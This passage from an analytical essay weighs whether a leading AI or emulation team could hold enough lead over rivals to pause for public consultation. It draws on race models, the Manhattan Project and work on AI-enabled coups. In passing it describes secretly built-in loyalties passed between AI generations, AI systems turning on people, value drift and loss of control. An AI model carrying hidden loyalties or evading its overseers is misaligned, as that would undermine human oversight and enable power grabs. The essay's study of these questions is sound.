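Kokotajlo later found a different flaw, which he thought his critics had all missed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he says he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with one measured in calendar time. When everyone discovers things ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

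Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If progress everywhere speeds up until the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas that the follower lacks.

Kokotajlo compares two projects that hoard everything and follow the same path to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind. If the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public research, this is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout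 the transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

The mistake matters even more to a team that wants to consult people than to a would-be conqueror. On Kokotajlo's account, faster progress also shortens the lead a conqueror needs. If that lead is thirty years at 100 ideas a year, it is three years at 1,000 ideas a year, because both come to 3,000 ideas. A team that is 300 ideas ahead is therefore as far from domination as before. But people still take just as long to give their opinions, and a 300-idea lead now gives the team less than four months to wait for them instead of three years.

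Kokotajlo still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough to dominate others, and that leads of that length are fairly common. He also thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Such a company would be producing much of the research that drives progress, and could withhold it from its competitors.

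### Whether a country could outgrow the rest

Countries are better placed than companies to keep a lead, and a country might not even need to hoard ideas if its economy grew faster than everyone else's. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative analysis by Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, considers this possibility but not whether other countries would use force to prevent it.

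Two countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Forethought argues that the larger one could start to grow faster once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because a country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast and pulls further ahead until it produces almost everything. This would eventually require output to double every couple of years or less. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth by much.

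Trade weakens the argument because countries that trade freely grow as a single economy, so the size of the whole trading bloc is what counts. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to grow alone, the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (Multiplying the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73%.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

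A bloc that excluded the rest of the world might later split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25, and all of them can foresee this. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together. It also thinks a single country would not face the problem, because its government could stop any part from breaking away.

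No country makes everything it needs. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and cutting it would be expensive for everyone. Forethought thinks a leader might accept that expense, perhaps by separating from the others gradually, because a few weeks or months of slower growth would be a small loss when economies double so quickly.

Forethought takes most seriously the objection that followers can copy the leader. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others had invented. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, the announcement alone made similar systems easier to build. American companies would also want to sell AI services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American company's AI system might show German workers how to build better robots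 in German factories, and the next generation of robots would then start out in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the United States richer. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

A single company would find this harder. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and it would have to control more than half of the world's physical capital before the monopoly ended. Forethought puts the existing stock at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion and held its monopoly for nine months would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought estimates about one doubling a year just after human-level AI, though it later judged faster doubling more plausible because the company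 might by then have AI well beyond human level.

### When gaps close and when they widen

Forethought describes a path by which a lead could grow but doesn't say how often leads would shrink instead. Sytsma (2026) built a model to find out in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND. In the model, two blocs, a leader and a follower, compete using AI that can replace human workers entirely. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and how much hardware they have. The leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead. After that, how each gap changes depends only on its own size and the size of the other two.

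When hardware is plentiful, and with simpler letters than Sytsma's, the changes in the two main gaps are

change in quality gap = *a* × quality gap + *b* × use gap

change in use gap = *c* × quality gap + *d* × use gap

The numbers *a* and *d* describe what each gap would do on its own. If followers copy the leader's technology, *a* is negative and the quality gap tends to close. If better AI helps its owner improve AI faster than rivals can copy it, *a* is positive. The number *b* measures how much a bloc learns from using its AI widely, and *c* how much better AI increases use. The blocs converge if

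*a* + *d* < 0 and *a* × *d* > *b* × *c*

so copying has to be strong compared with the feedback between quality and use. In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *d* are both −0.25, which would halve each gap in less than three years, while *b* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.1. The product *a* × *d* is then 0.0625, far more than 0.005, and the follower catches up. In another, the gaps still tend to close, at −0.2 each, but *b* and *c* are both 0.9. Their product, 0.81, is far more than 0.04, so the leader pulls away even though its AI does not improve itself. A shortage of hardware can slow the leader down, but it can also protect the lead if the leader's extra income buys hardware faster than the follower can.

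Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with random values. The ranges below run across slow and fast investment.

| Head start | Runs in which the blocs converge | Runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the values, so they are not probabilities. The values of *a* range from −0.30 to 0.50, and five eighths of the runs have a positive *a*. In those runs the quality gap feeds itself and the blocs always diverge. When *a* is negative, more than half of the runs converge. About 96% of the 100-fold gaps came from runs with a positive *a*. In the runs that diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after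 20 years.

A longer head start makes the final gap larger but hardly changes whether the blocs converge. This is encouraging for a leader that wants to consult, since hurrying won't save a lead that copying will erode anyway. If the blocs are going to diverge, pausing reduces the leader's advantage but still leaves it in front. Because the model is linear in logarithms, halving all the leader's initial advantages on a log scale would turn a 100-fold gap into a tenfold one. But if a follower used the pauses to get ahead, the same feedback would widen its lead over the team that had stopped to consult.

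The gap also grows slowly by the standards of accelerated minds. Even when AI improved itself, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer. That leaves plenty of time for consultation, but also for rivals to interfere. Sytsma tested what rivals could do once the leader was five times richer. A strong attempt to deny the leader hardware and slow its research prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases if the leader's AI was not improving itself, but in only about 12% if it was. Acting earlier worked better, so rivals have most reason to interfere while the gap is still small, which is when an early consultation would take place.

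The model leaves out alliances and assumes that the leader keeps control of its AI.

### Theft, sabotage and nuclear weapons

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the strongest case against counting on a lead. They argue that racing to build human-level AI is in nobody's interest, partly because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They think progress may be more continuous than people who favour racing often assume, so an actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who favour racing often imagine a level of AI that gives its owner power over everyone at the level below.

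Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons, and robots may not be good enough to build them quickly. A follower with nuclear weapons could still threaten to retaliate. To dominate it, the leader would have to be far enough ahead to undermine that threat, for example with new kinds of weapons or much better strategic decisions.

Followers can also cut the lead by stealing. An AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, fit into files that a thief can copy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security whose highest level can withstand the best efforts of a powerful state. In 2025 they put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and thought no quick fix would raise the companies to level 4 or 5 within a few months. A rival can also use distillation, which means paying for access to a model and training its own model on the answers.

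A thief that copies the leader's newest model is behind only by the time it needs to get the model working. If the thief can steal a new copy every month, the leader can never be much more than a month ahead in software, however fast the leader works. The leader keeps its hardware advantage, because a thief can't copy a data centre. A thief who copied an emulated engineer would also get everything the engineer remembered about the project, but the engineer might not cooperate.

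Kokotajlo's argument depended on spying staying close to its present rate. In a later interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he called it "quite plausible" that China would steal the weights of a leading American company's model, and said that such espionage was happening all the time. He could still be right that spying won't speed up as much as research. But if spies can already take a company's most valuable file, a rival could catch up without any increase in spying.

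Consultation makes secrecy harder still. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race encourages secrecy, while public deliberation needs openness. A team that consults a citizens' panel has to tell its members enough to understand the question, and some of that may be what rivals most want to know. The team could protect its lead by asking about aims and leaving out methods, which would leave the panel less informed, or by using a small panel sworn to secrecy, which would give fewer people a say.

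Rivals that cannot steal a team's work could still try to destroy it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that if one country seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, others would consider sabotage or even missile strikes on its data centres, which could stop its work almost at once. A team that only wants time to consult is less of a threat than one that wants conquest, but its rivals may not be able to tell the difference. A longer lead gives the team more time, but it also gives rivals more reason to attack.

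An intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one, might put the leader too far ahead to catch before anyone could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the faster this happens, the more likely the leader is to lose control of its own AI, and then no human group would hold the advantage. A leader could lose control of emulations in the same way if their values drift. A leader that raced through the explosion to secure its lead would skip the consultations that the lead was supposed to allow time for.

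The two authors say that none of this is conclusive. AI might improve security as well as help thieves, and countries might not dare to attack each other's data centres.

### What a lead must do to defeat the race argument

A lead defeats the race argument only if it is at least as long, in calendar time, as the wait for ordinary people. This condition is the least disputed, at least for short consultations. Even Hanson, who expects many competitors and constant leaks, accepts that the first emulation project might be about a year ahead.

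The lead also has to last while everyone speeds up. If the leader takes most of its ideas from public research, Kokotajlo's correction implies that its lead will shrink even if nobody steals from it and it makes no mistakes. To keep its lead, it needs either a large share of the world's progress or more hardware than its followers can get. Kokotajlo thinks 30% of the research might be enough, whereas Forethought thinks a country trying to outgrow the rest would need over half of world output. In Sytsma's model, the lead can grow or shrink depending on how fast followers copy. Nobody has measured how fast copying would be in an economy run by emulations or advanced AI.

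The team's secrets must stay safe for as long as it waits, including those it has to share with the people it consults. Shulman's examples of companies and armed forces suggest that months of secrecy are possible, but the state of computer security in 2025 suggests that they are unlikely against a determined government. A leader with much more hardware than anyone else could stay ahead despite some theft, but one that was ahead only in software could not.

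Rivals must also be unable or unwilling to attack the leader while it waits. This may be the hardest condition to judge in advance, because it depends on what rivals believe about the leader's intentions.

A team that fails one of these tests will not necessarily end up in a rival's power. Once it has fallen behind, the danger depends on how large a lead the rival needs to dominate it. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that domination takes a very large lead, a team could consult, fall a few months behind and still be safe, particularly if it belonged to a country with nuclear weapons. In that case the race argument fails even for teams that were never ahead. If Kokotajlo is right that a four-month lead could be enough, a team that was six months ahead and waited ten months for an answer could fall four months behind and lose everything.

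## What a team without rivals would do

A team with no rivals could wait a month for ordinary people to answer a question without falling behind anyone, but it would still have to want to ask them. Without the race argument as an excuse, it may find other reasons not to. Consultation is slow, the answer may be unwelcome, and after several subjective decades of running its own affairs, the team may see little point in hearing from people who know far less about its work.

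Rivals also give a team reasons to be accountable. Bostrom writes that a badly run country today can be rescued when other countries overtake or invade it, its people leave, foreign technology arrives, or reformers point to a neighbour that does better. None of this could happen to a bad singleton, which might last forever if its surveillance were good enough.

A team can lack rivals without being a singleton. If one company owned the only accelerated team in the world, a court could still make the company hold a public vote, as long as the police could switch off its computers. Later the team might be strong enough to ignore the court. Outsiders who want to make the team consult the public must do so before then, and the faster the team is, the less calendar time they have.

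### Competition inside a monopoly

A monopoly's departments, copies and working methods still compete for computing time. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging the leading Western efforts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any work a person can), and notes that teams inside the merged project might keep racing each other. If the workers are emulations, such a race can change the makeup of the workforce, because a manager who likes a department's results can run more copies of the people in it.

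Suppose that one copy in a hundred gets 2% more done because it never stops to ask outsiders anything. Each subjective month, managers divide computing time between the two groups in proportion to their output the previous month, and each group fills its share with more copies of itself. The ratio of copies that don't ask to copies that do then grows by 2% a month. After 20 subjective years, or about a calendar week at *k* = 1,000, that ratio has risen about 116-fold and the copies that don't ask are in the majority. This happens without any manager deciding to stop consulting outsiders, and all the managers may still say they favour it.

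Working methods can spread in the same way. If one department spends a subjective week preparing each question for the public and another writes only a paragraph, the second will finish more projects, and other departments will probably imitate it.

A monopoly can stop this more easily than a competing firm can. Its managers could fix each department's share of the hardware, or reward departments for consulting well, without falling behind a rival. But they have to notice the problem first. If the managers are emulations too, and owe their promotions and extra copies to their departments' output, they have been through the same selection.

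### Copies that start again from a saved state

Shulman proposes a more thorough remedy than watching for drift, which is to keep replacing copies from a saved original. Before relying on a saved state, the team would test copies of it with psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the software directly, until it had a clear picture of the emulation's loyalties. It would then delete each working copy before the copy had time to change.

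The emulations would have to agree to this, and Shulman thinks some would. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other emulations might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death in battle, so long as another copy carried on the work.

Resetting copies to a tested version would make infrequent consultation much less dangerous. If the team reset every copy once a subjective month, no member would be more than a month older than the version that passed the tests, even if more than a decade of the team's own time passed between consultations. The public could help choose that version in one long consultation before the team speeds up.

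But the team's plans can drift even if its members don't. A fresh copy has to rely on earlier copies' notes, and at *k* = 1,000, a copy started from a state saved a calendar week ago has no memory of the team's last 19 years. Shulman proposes saving new states once a copy has learned what a task requires. Each new state needs its own tests, and if managers choose among the new states by output, they bring back the selection that resetting was supposed to end.

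Resetting also makes almost any rule enforceable. Shulman imagines a government copying one saved state billions of times to staff its army, police and civil service, with perhaps one copy to watch every other resident. Such a government could ban weapons of mass destruction or dangerous experiments on emulations. It could uphold a liberal democratic constitution indefinitely or create what Shulman calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He would also use mixed teams of copies to police treaties. Because the method preserves whatever values the first copies had, Shulman puts most weight on choosing and testing the earliest emulations well, before competition has shaped them.

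Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are harder to maintain than Shulman supposes. Successful species and organisations share values closely within one brain or one firm, but much less across a nation. Hanson thinks this is partly because a mind's values may not be stored separately, where a team could copy and check them. When parts of a large system adapt to different work, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work.

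Constant resetting would also slow innovation. If one copy spends years on chip design and another spends years on law, there may be no way to merge what they learn into one mind. The single copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Choosing emulations for extreme loyalty would probably also reduce other abilities, such as mental agility, because people have already evolved over a long time to work in loyal teams.

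Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could achieve most of what Shulman wants at less expense. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its computer. He concludes that emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than people do, but none on the scale of a civilisation.

This is a good reply to Shulman's claim that superorganisms would win in an open market, where a rival could avoid these costs. It is weaker against a monopoly, which could accept slower innovation in return for stable values. Contracts also need enforcement, and a monopoly with no outside court would have to enforce its own. Hanson's doubt that anyone can easily check a mind's values applies in both cases, and is a serious problem for a team that plans to run a billion copies of one state.

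### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany was not close to building one, and *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) uses the project's papers to trace how its leaders found out.

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German scientists knew whatever the Americans knew. The warning also supported his case for a bigger American effort. At about the same time, the Germans were deciding that a bomb would be too expensive to build during the war and that nobody else was likely to build one either.

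By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no meaningful progress, and had told the Americans. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he too thought a German bomb unlikely, but could not treat that conclusion as final while any real doubt remained. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress that the country was "probably in a race with the enemy". When he briefed some of them again in June, he spoke of the race in the past tense.

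Samuel Goudsmit was the scientific head of a mission that followed Allied troops into Europe to look for German atomic research. In November 1944 he concluded from documents found in Strasbourg that Germany had no bomb and would not have one in any reasonable time. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him later calling the documents "irrefutable". Wellerstein finds that Goudsmit was less certain at the time and wanted further confirmation, and that Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

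Work at Los Alamos continued after the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British group there, asked to leave once he learned they had stopped, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

*Rotblat Account*, written 40 years later, gives the reasons Rotblat heard from colleagues who stayed. The most common was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and would argue about its use after the test. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral worries about the project and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

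The Manhattan Project's leaders had other targets in mind well before Germany dropped out of the race. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told President Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they were thinking of Japan instead of Germany. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words, and one dinner remark is weak evidence of policy. But by then the project clearly did not depend on the German threat.

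Secrecy made it hard for anyone on the project to ask whether the work should go on. When Rotblat said he wanted to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of spying. The chief admitted the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but it never reached President Truman.

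The race argument's second premise, that rivals exist, was therefore false for about three years, and the project's leaders believed it for much of that time. An accelerated team could make the same mistake. It would be hard to prove that no secret rival existed, and a cautious leader can treat a small remaining doubt as a reason to keep going, as Groves did. Even a leader who knew there was no rival might find it hard to stop. Forethought suggests that a government that merged its AI projects to beat China might find it politically harder to pause later, even though it would have a longer lead.

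But the Manhattan Project still faced some time pressure. The war with Japan went on until August 1945, and a long public debate would have delayed a weapon that many people expected to shorten the war. A better test is what the United States did after the war, when nobody else had a bomb.

### Four years with the only bomb

American leaders expected their nuclear monopoly to last much longer than it did. According to War on the Rocks, Groves predicted 20 years and Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the American achievement. The CIA's July 1948 forecast was closer, with mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The agency repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

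In July 1948, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in five years, and in two at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one 14 months later. A leader that had planned its consultations around the five-year estimate would have lost its lead less than a quarter of the way through them. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, later told Congress that he did not think the agency had been surprised, since it was wrong by only "a few months". The National Security Archive reports that not all of his listeners agreed.

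The United States did not use its monopoly on the bomb to conquer anyone, and could not easily have done so. It had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, many Americans thought the bomb made up for the Soviet Union's much greater manpower. The government also kept making and testing weapons. In July 1946, a few weeks after proposing international control of atomic energy, it exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

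The United States consulted fairly few people about what to do with atomic technology. In January 1946 the secretary of state appointed a committee of five, which included Groves and Bush, to work out how to control it. A panel under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, did most of the detailed work, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist. Congress did debate atomic energy in public that year, and passed a law putting it under a civilian commission. But the law also cut off most exchange of atomic information with Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb under an agreement that gave them seats on a joint committee.

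The panel's plan, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, would have given an international body control over the dangerous parts of atomic energy, from uranium mines onwards. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present it to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishment for violators, and he wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to escape punishment.

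The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto and to the order of the plan's steps. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 LessWrong post, recounts that the Soviets would have had to admit intrusive inspectors at once in return for a promise that the United States would disarm eventually. They wanted a ban on the weapons first and controls afterwards. The Americans feared that this order would leave them without the bomb and with no way to detect cheating. The talks continued without result until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, which made the original bargain pointless.

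It is hard to say whether a more generous offer would have worked. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and had spies inside the American programme, so he had good reason to think he could get one without giving anything up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the period from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other dangerous technologies and found that radical plans for international control can win broad support, but that some of this support is tenuous or cynical. Some officials could back the Baruch Plan with little interest in the Soviet Union's answer, because they expected it to refuse.

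Still, the American record is better than critics of the race argument might fear. When the United States was the only country with the bomb, it offered, at least formally, to give it up. Voters could have removed Truman in 1948, and Congress could pass laws that those in control of the bomb had to obey. These institutions were older than the bomb, and a president with 50 bombs still depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

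Two cases from one country, with the same technology and many of the same people, can't show how often a team without rivals would consult. Everyone involved also thought at ordinary speed, so value drift was no faster than usual and asking the public would not have taken decades of subjective time. But the cases do show that removing a rival is not enough by itself to ensure that a team consults. American officials also misjudged their rivals. During the war, they overestimated Germany and thought they had no time to ask the public. After it, they underestimated the Soviet Union, which probably made a compromise seem less urgent.

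### One project or several

A president with an accelerated team might not depend on soldiers or officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could allow a few people, or even one, to seize control of an established democracy. Dictators have always needed many people to fight, govern and work for them, and some may refuse. AI systems that replaced those people could be loyal to one person.

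Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers that reinforce each other. Leaders could openly order AI staff to obey them above everyone else. They could secretly build loyalty to themselves into AI systems that the army later uses, and have each generation of systems pass it on to the next. Or they could keep the best systems for themselves, which would give them better weapons research, hacking and political advice than anyone who might oppose them.

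An emulated soldier might refuse an illegal order, as the human original might have. But a leader could use Shulman's tests to find a saved state that would obey, and copy only that one. Emulations protect against a coup only if someone other than the leader chooses whom to copy.

Davidson and colleagues think a coup would be possible even if several companies were equally advanced, but much more likely if a single project dominated. No outsider would have the skill to check the project's systems for hidden loyalties, and its own AI auditors might share those loyalties. The army and government would depend on one supplier, so one hidden flaw could affect everything they used. The project would also have less reason to let anyone else use its best systems, because it would have no competitors to win customers from.

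They recommend against merging AI projects unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government merged them anyway, they would want the legislature and the courts to oversee the project, ideally with allied countries, and no single official to make major decisions alone. Several companies could sell services based on the project's models. Employees, outside auditors and politicians from all the main parties would have access to powerful systems or at least see how others used them.

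Much of this means consulting people who have the power to refuse. Consultation would take up their time and move at human speed, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that many of their security measures would also slow the work down. A project without rivals could accept the delay most easily, but it could also drop the safeguards most easily. Forethought writes that in a single project such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". It tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good.

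*An international project to develop AGI*, by others at Forethought, makes the opposite case. It tentatively favours one project run by a group of democratic countries, partly because a temporary monopoly would give that project room to slow down. Being able to pause for even a few months at a time "could be hugely valuable", and a team that wanted to consult would also need that ability.

The model for this project is Intelsat, the international organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what rules the AI should follow and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founding members. The other eight founders would have 15% of the votes in total, so to reach two thirds the United States would need all of them,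 or some of the countries that joined later. Each founder could also shut down the project's data centres and would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

These arrangements would give the allies some power, but the United States could block anything it disliked, and people outside the member countries would have little say. The note's author has since become more hesitant about the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself less explosively than he had feared and that ordinary commercial pressure will make it safe.

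Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if the first project to build AGI quickly went on to build something far more capable, its governing board could end up running the world without anyone having planned it. The note therefore recommends a temporary arrangement that members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years, with each country's share of the votes fixed in advance. With one vote per person, a country that could create digital citizens could outvote the others by making more copies of those citizens. An accelerated team would have the same problem if it consulted its own emulations along with the public.

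Another argument for a single project is that each extra one adds a separate chance of disaster. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's earlier piece, *Should there be just one western AGI project*, compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some very bad ones. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a system that turns on people, one project carries a 5% risk, two carry almost 10%, and six about 26%. The commenter thinks attack is easier than defence, so one bad system could do more harm than several good ones could prevent. More projects can also raise the risk of theft. A spy with a 50% chance of robbing a single project might have only a 33% chance against each of three, but a 70% chance of robbing at least one.

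A co-author replied that a single good project might rescue the rest, for example by finding a reliable way to align AI and sharing it. That would work only if the others adopted it. The calculation also treats each project's risk as fixed, although a monopoly that drifts has no healthy competitor to expose or restrain it.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post that summarises the report by Davidson and colleagues, suggested that a human coup might be the better outcome if it ended the race that made a hostile AI likely, and if rule by one person were only a tenth as bad as rule by a hostile AI. One reply was that the attempt would give a hostile AI its best opportunity, because anybody who tried it would have to trust AI systems with enormous power and could not easily use people to supervise them, since most people would oppose the plan.

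The author who had defended having several projects later became more worried that they would race each other. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six. With two, each would have a rival, and neither could wait long for an answer unless the other waited too.

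## When rivals do better by slowing down together

Two equally fast teams can both wait for ordinary people without falling behind if they wait at the same time. But each could get ahead by working through the other's pause, and each knows that the other could too. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this choice, but the results apply only partly here, because teams in the models slow down to make their AI safer, whereas a team that consults people wants to catch value drift.

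### Why both teams race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the case for racing into a table of payoffs, in which only the ranking of the numbers matters, then changed the numbers twice to reflect their objections.

| The team | Its rival | Payoff as supporters of racing see it | If racing together is more dangerous | If winning is also worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 3 | 3 | 3 |
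| Races | Waits | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Waits | Races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of payoffs, both teams would rather wait together (3 each) than race together (2 each). But racing earns a team 4 instead of 3 if its rival waits, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. So each team races no matter what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

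If the race becomes more dangerous for both teams, the payoff from racing together falls to 1. The outcome is worse, but neither team's decision changes, because racing still yields 4 rather than 3 against a rival that waits and 1 rather than 0 against a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff from racing alone to 3, since the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But a team still loses nothing by racing against a rival that waits, and still gains by racing against one that races.

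When its rival waits, a team does better to wait too only if racing alone is worth less than 3, the value to each team of waiting together. That might be the case if one reckless team could cause a catastrophe by itself. If racing alone were worth 2, each team would do best to copy the other, so both would wait if they trusted each other and both would race if they did not. If racing together were worse than losing, a team should wait even when its rival raced.

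Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found that developers race against their shared interest only at intermediate levels of risk. In their model, developers tend to copy whichever approach earns the most. Unsafe developers work faster but may lose everything in a disaster. If they work 1.5 times as fast and a very large prize is close, everyone would be better off developing safely once the chance of disaster exceeds 33%, but safe development spreads only once it exceeds 78%. Between those figures, developers keep racing although they would all gain if everyone developed safely. Below 33%, racing is better for the whole group, so the developers have no reason to restrain each other.

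### More rivals, more enmity and more knowledge

Most later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which was published as a journal article in 2016. In its model, each of *n* teams has an ability to build AI, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, and the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity, *e*, if a rival succeeds. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

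Suppose that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But it has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

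or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Adding teams or enmity therefore lowers safety. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own ability, and when they know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
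| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of ability makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks too. When everyone's ability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead in ability over the second team, divided by *e*. If safety stands for time spent consulting people, a leader with a larger lead consults for longer, whatever its absolute ability. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but when ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability, adding teams makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

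Each team in this model chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do. Real teams may be able to watch each other and slow down only as long as their rivals do.

### How dangerous racing has to be

It seems natural that a large enough danger would stop a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may make no difference. Let *V* be the value of the finished AI, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, and *D* the harm to each side if it is not. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

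deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)*D*

A team that deploys first gains the difference, π*V* − *I*, which does not depend on *D* because the team would suffer the same disaster if its rival went first. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds back can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to strike.

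The calculation assumes that one of the two teams is about to deploy, so waiting only changes which one does. If one team's waiting leads the other to wait too, it reduces the danger. Tan accepts that a large danger can support restraint before a race begins, as it does in a RAND model once the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

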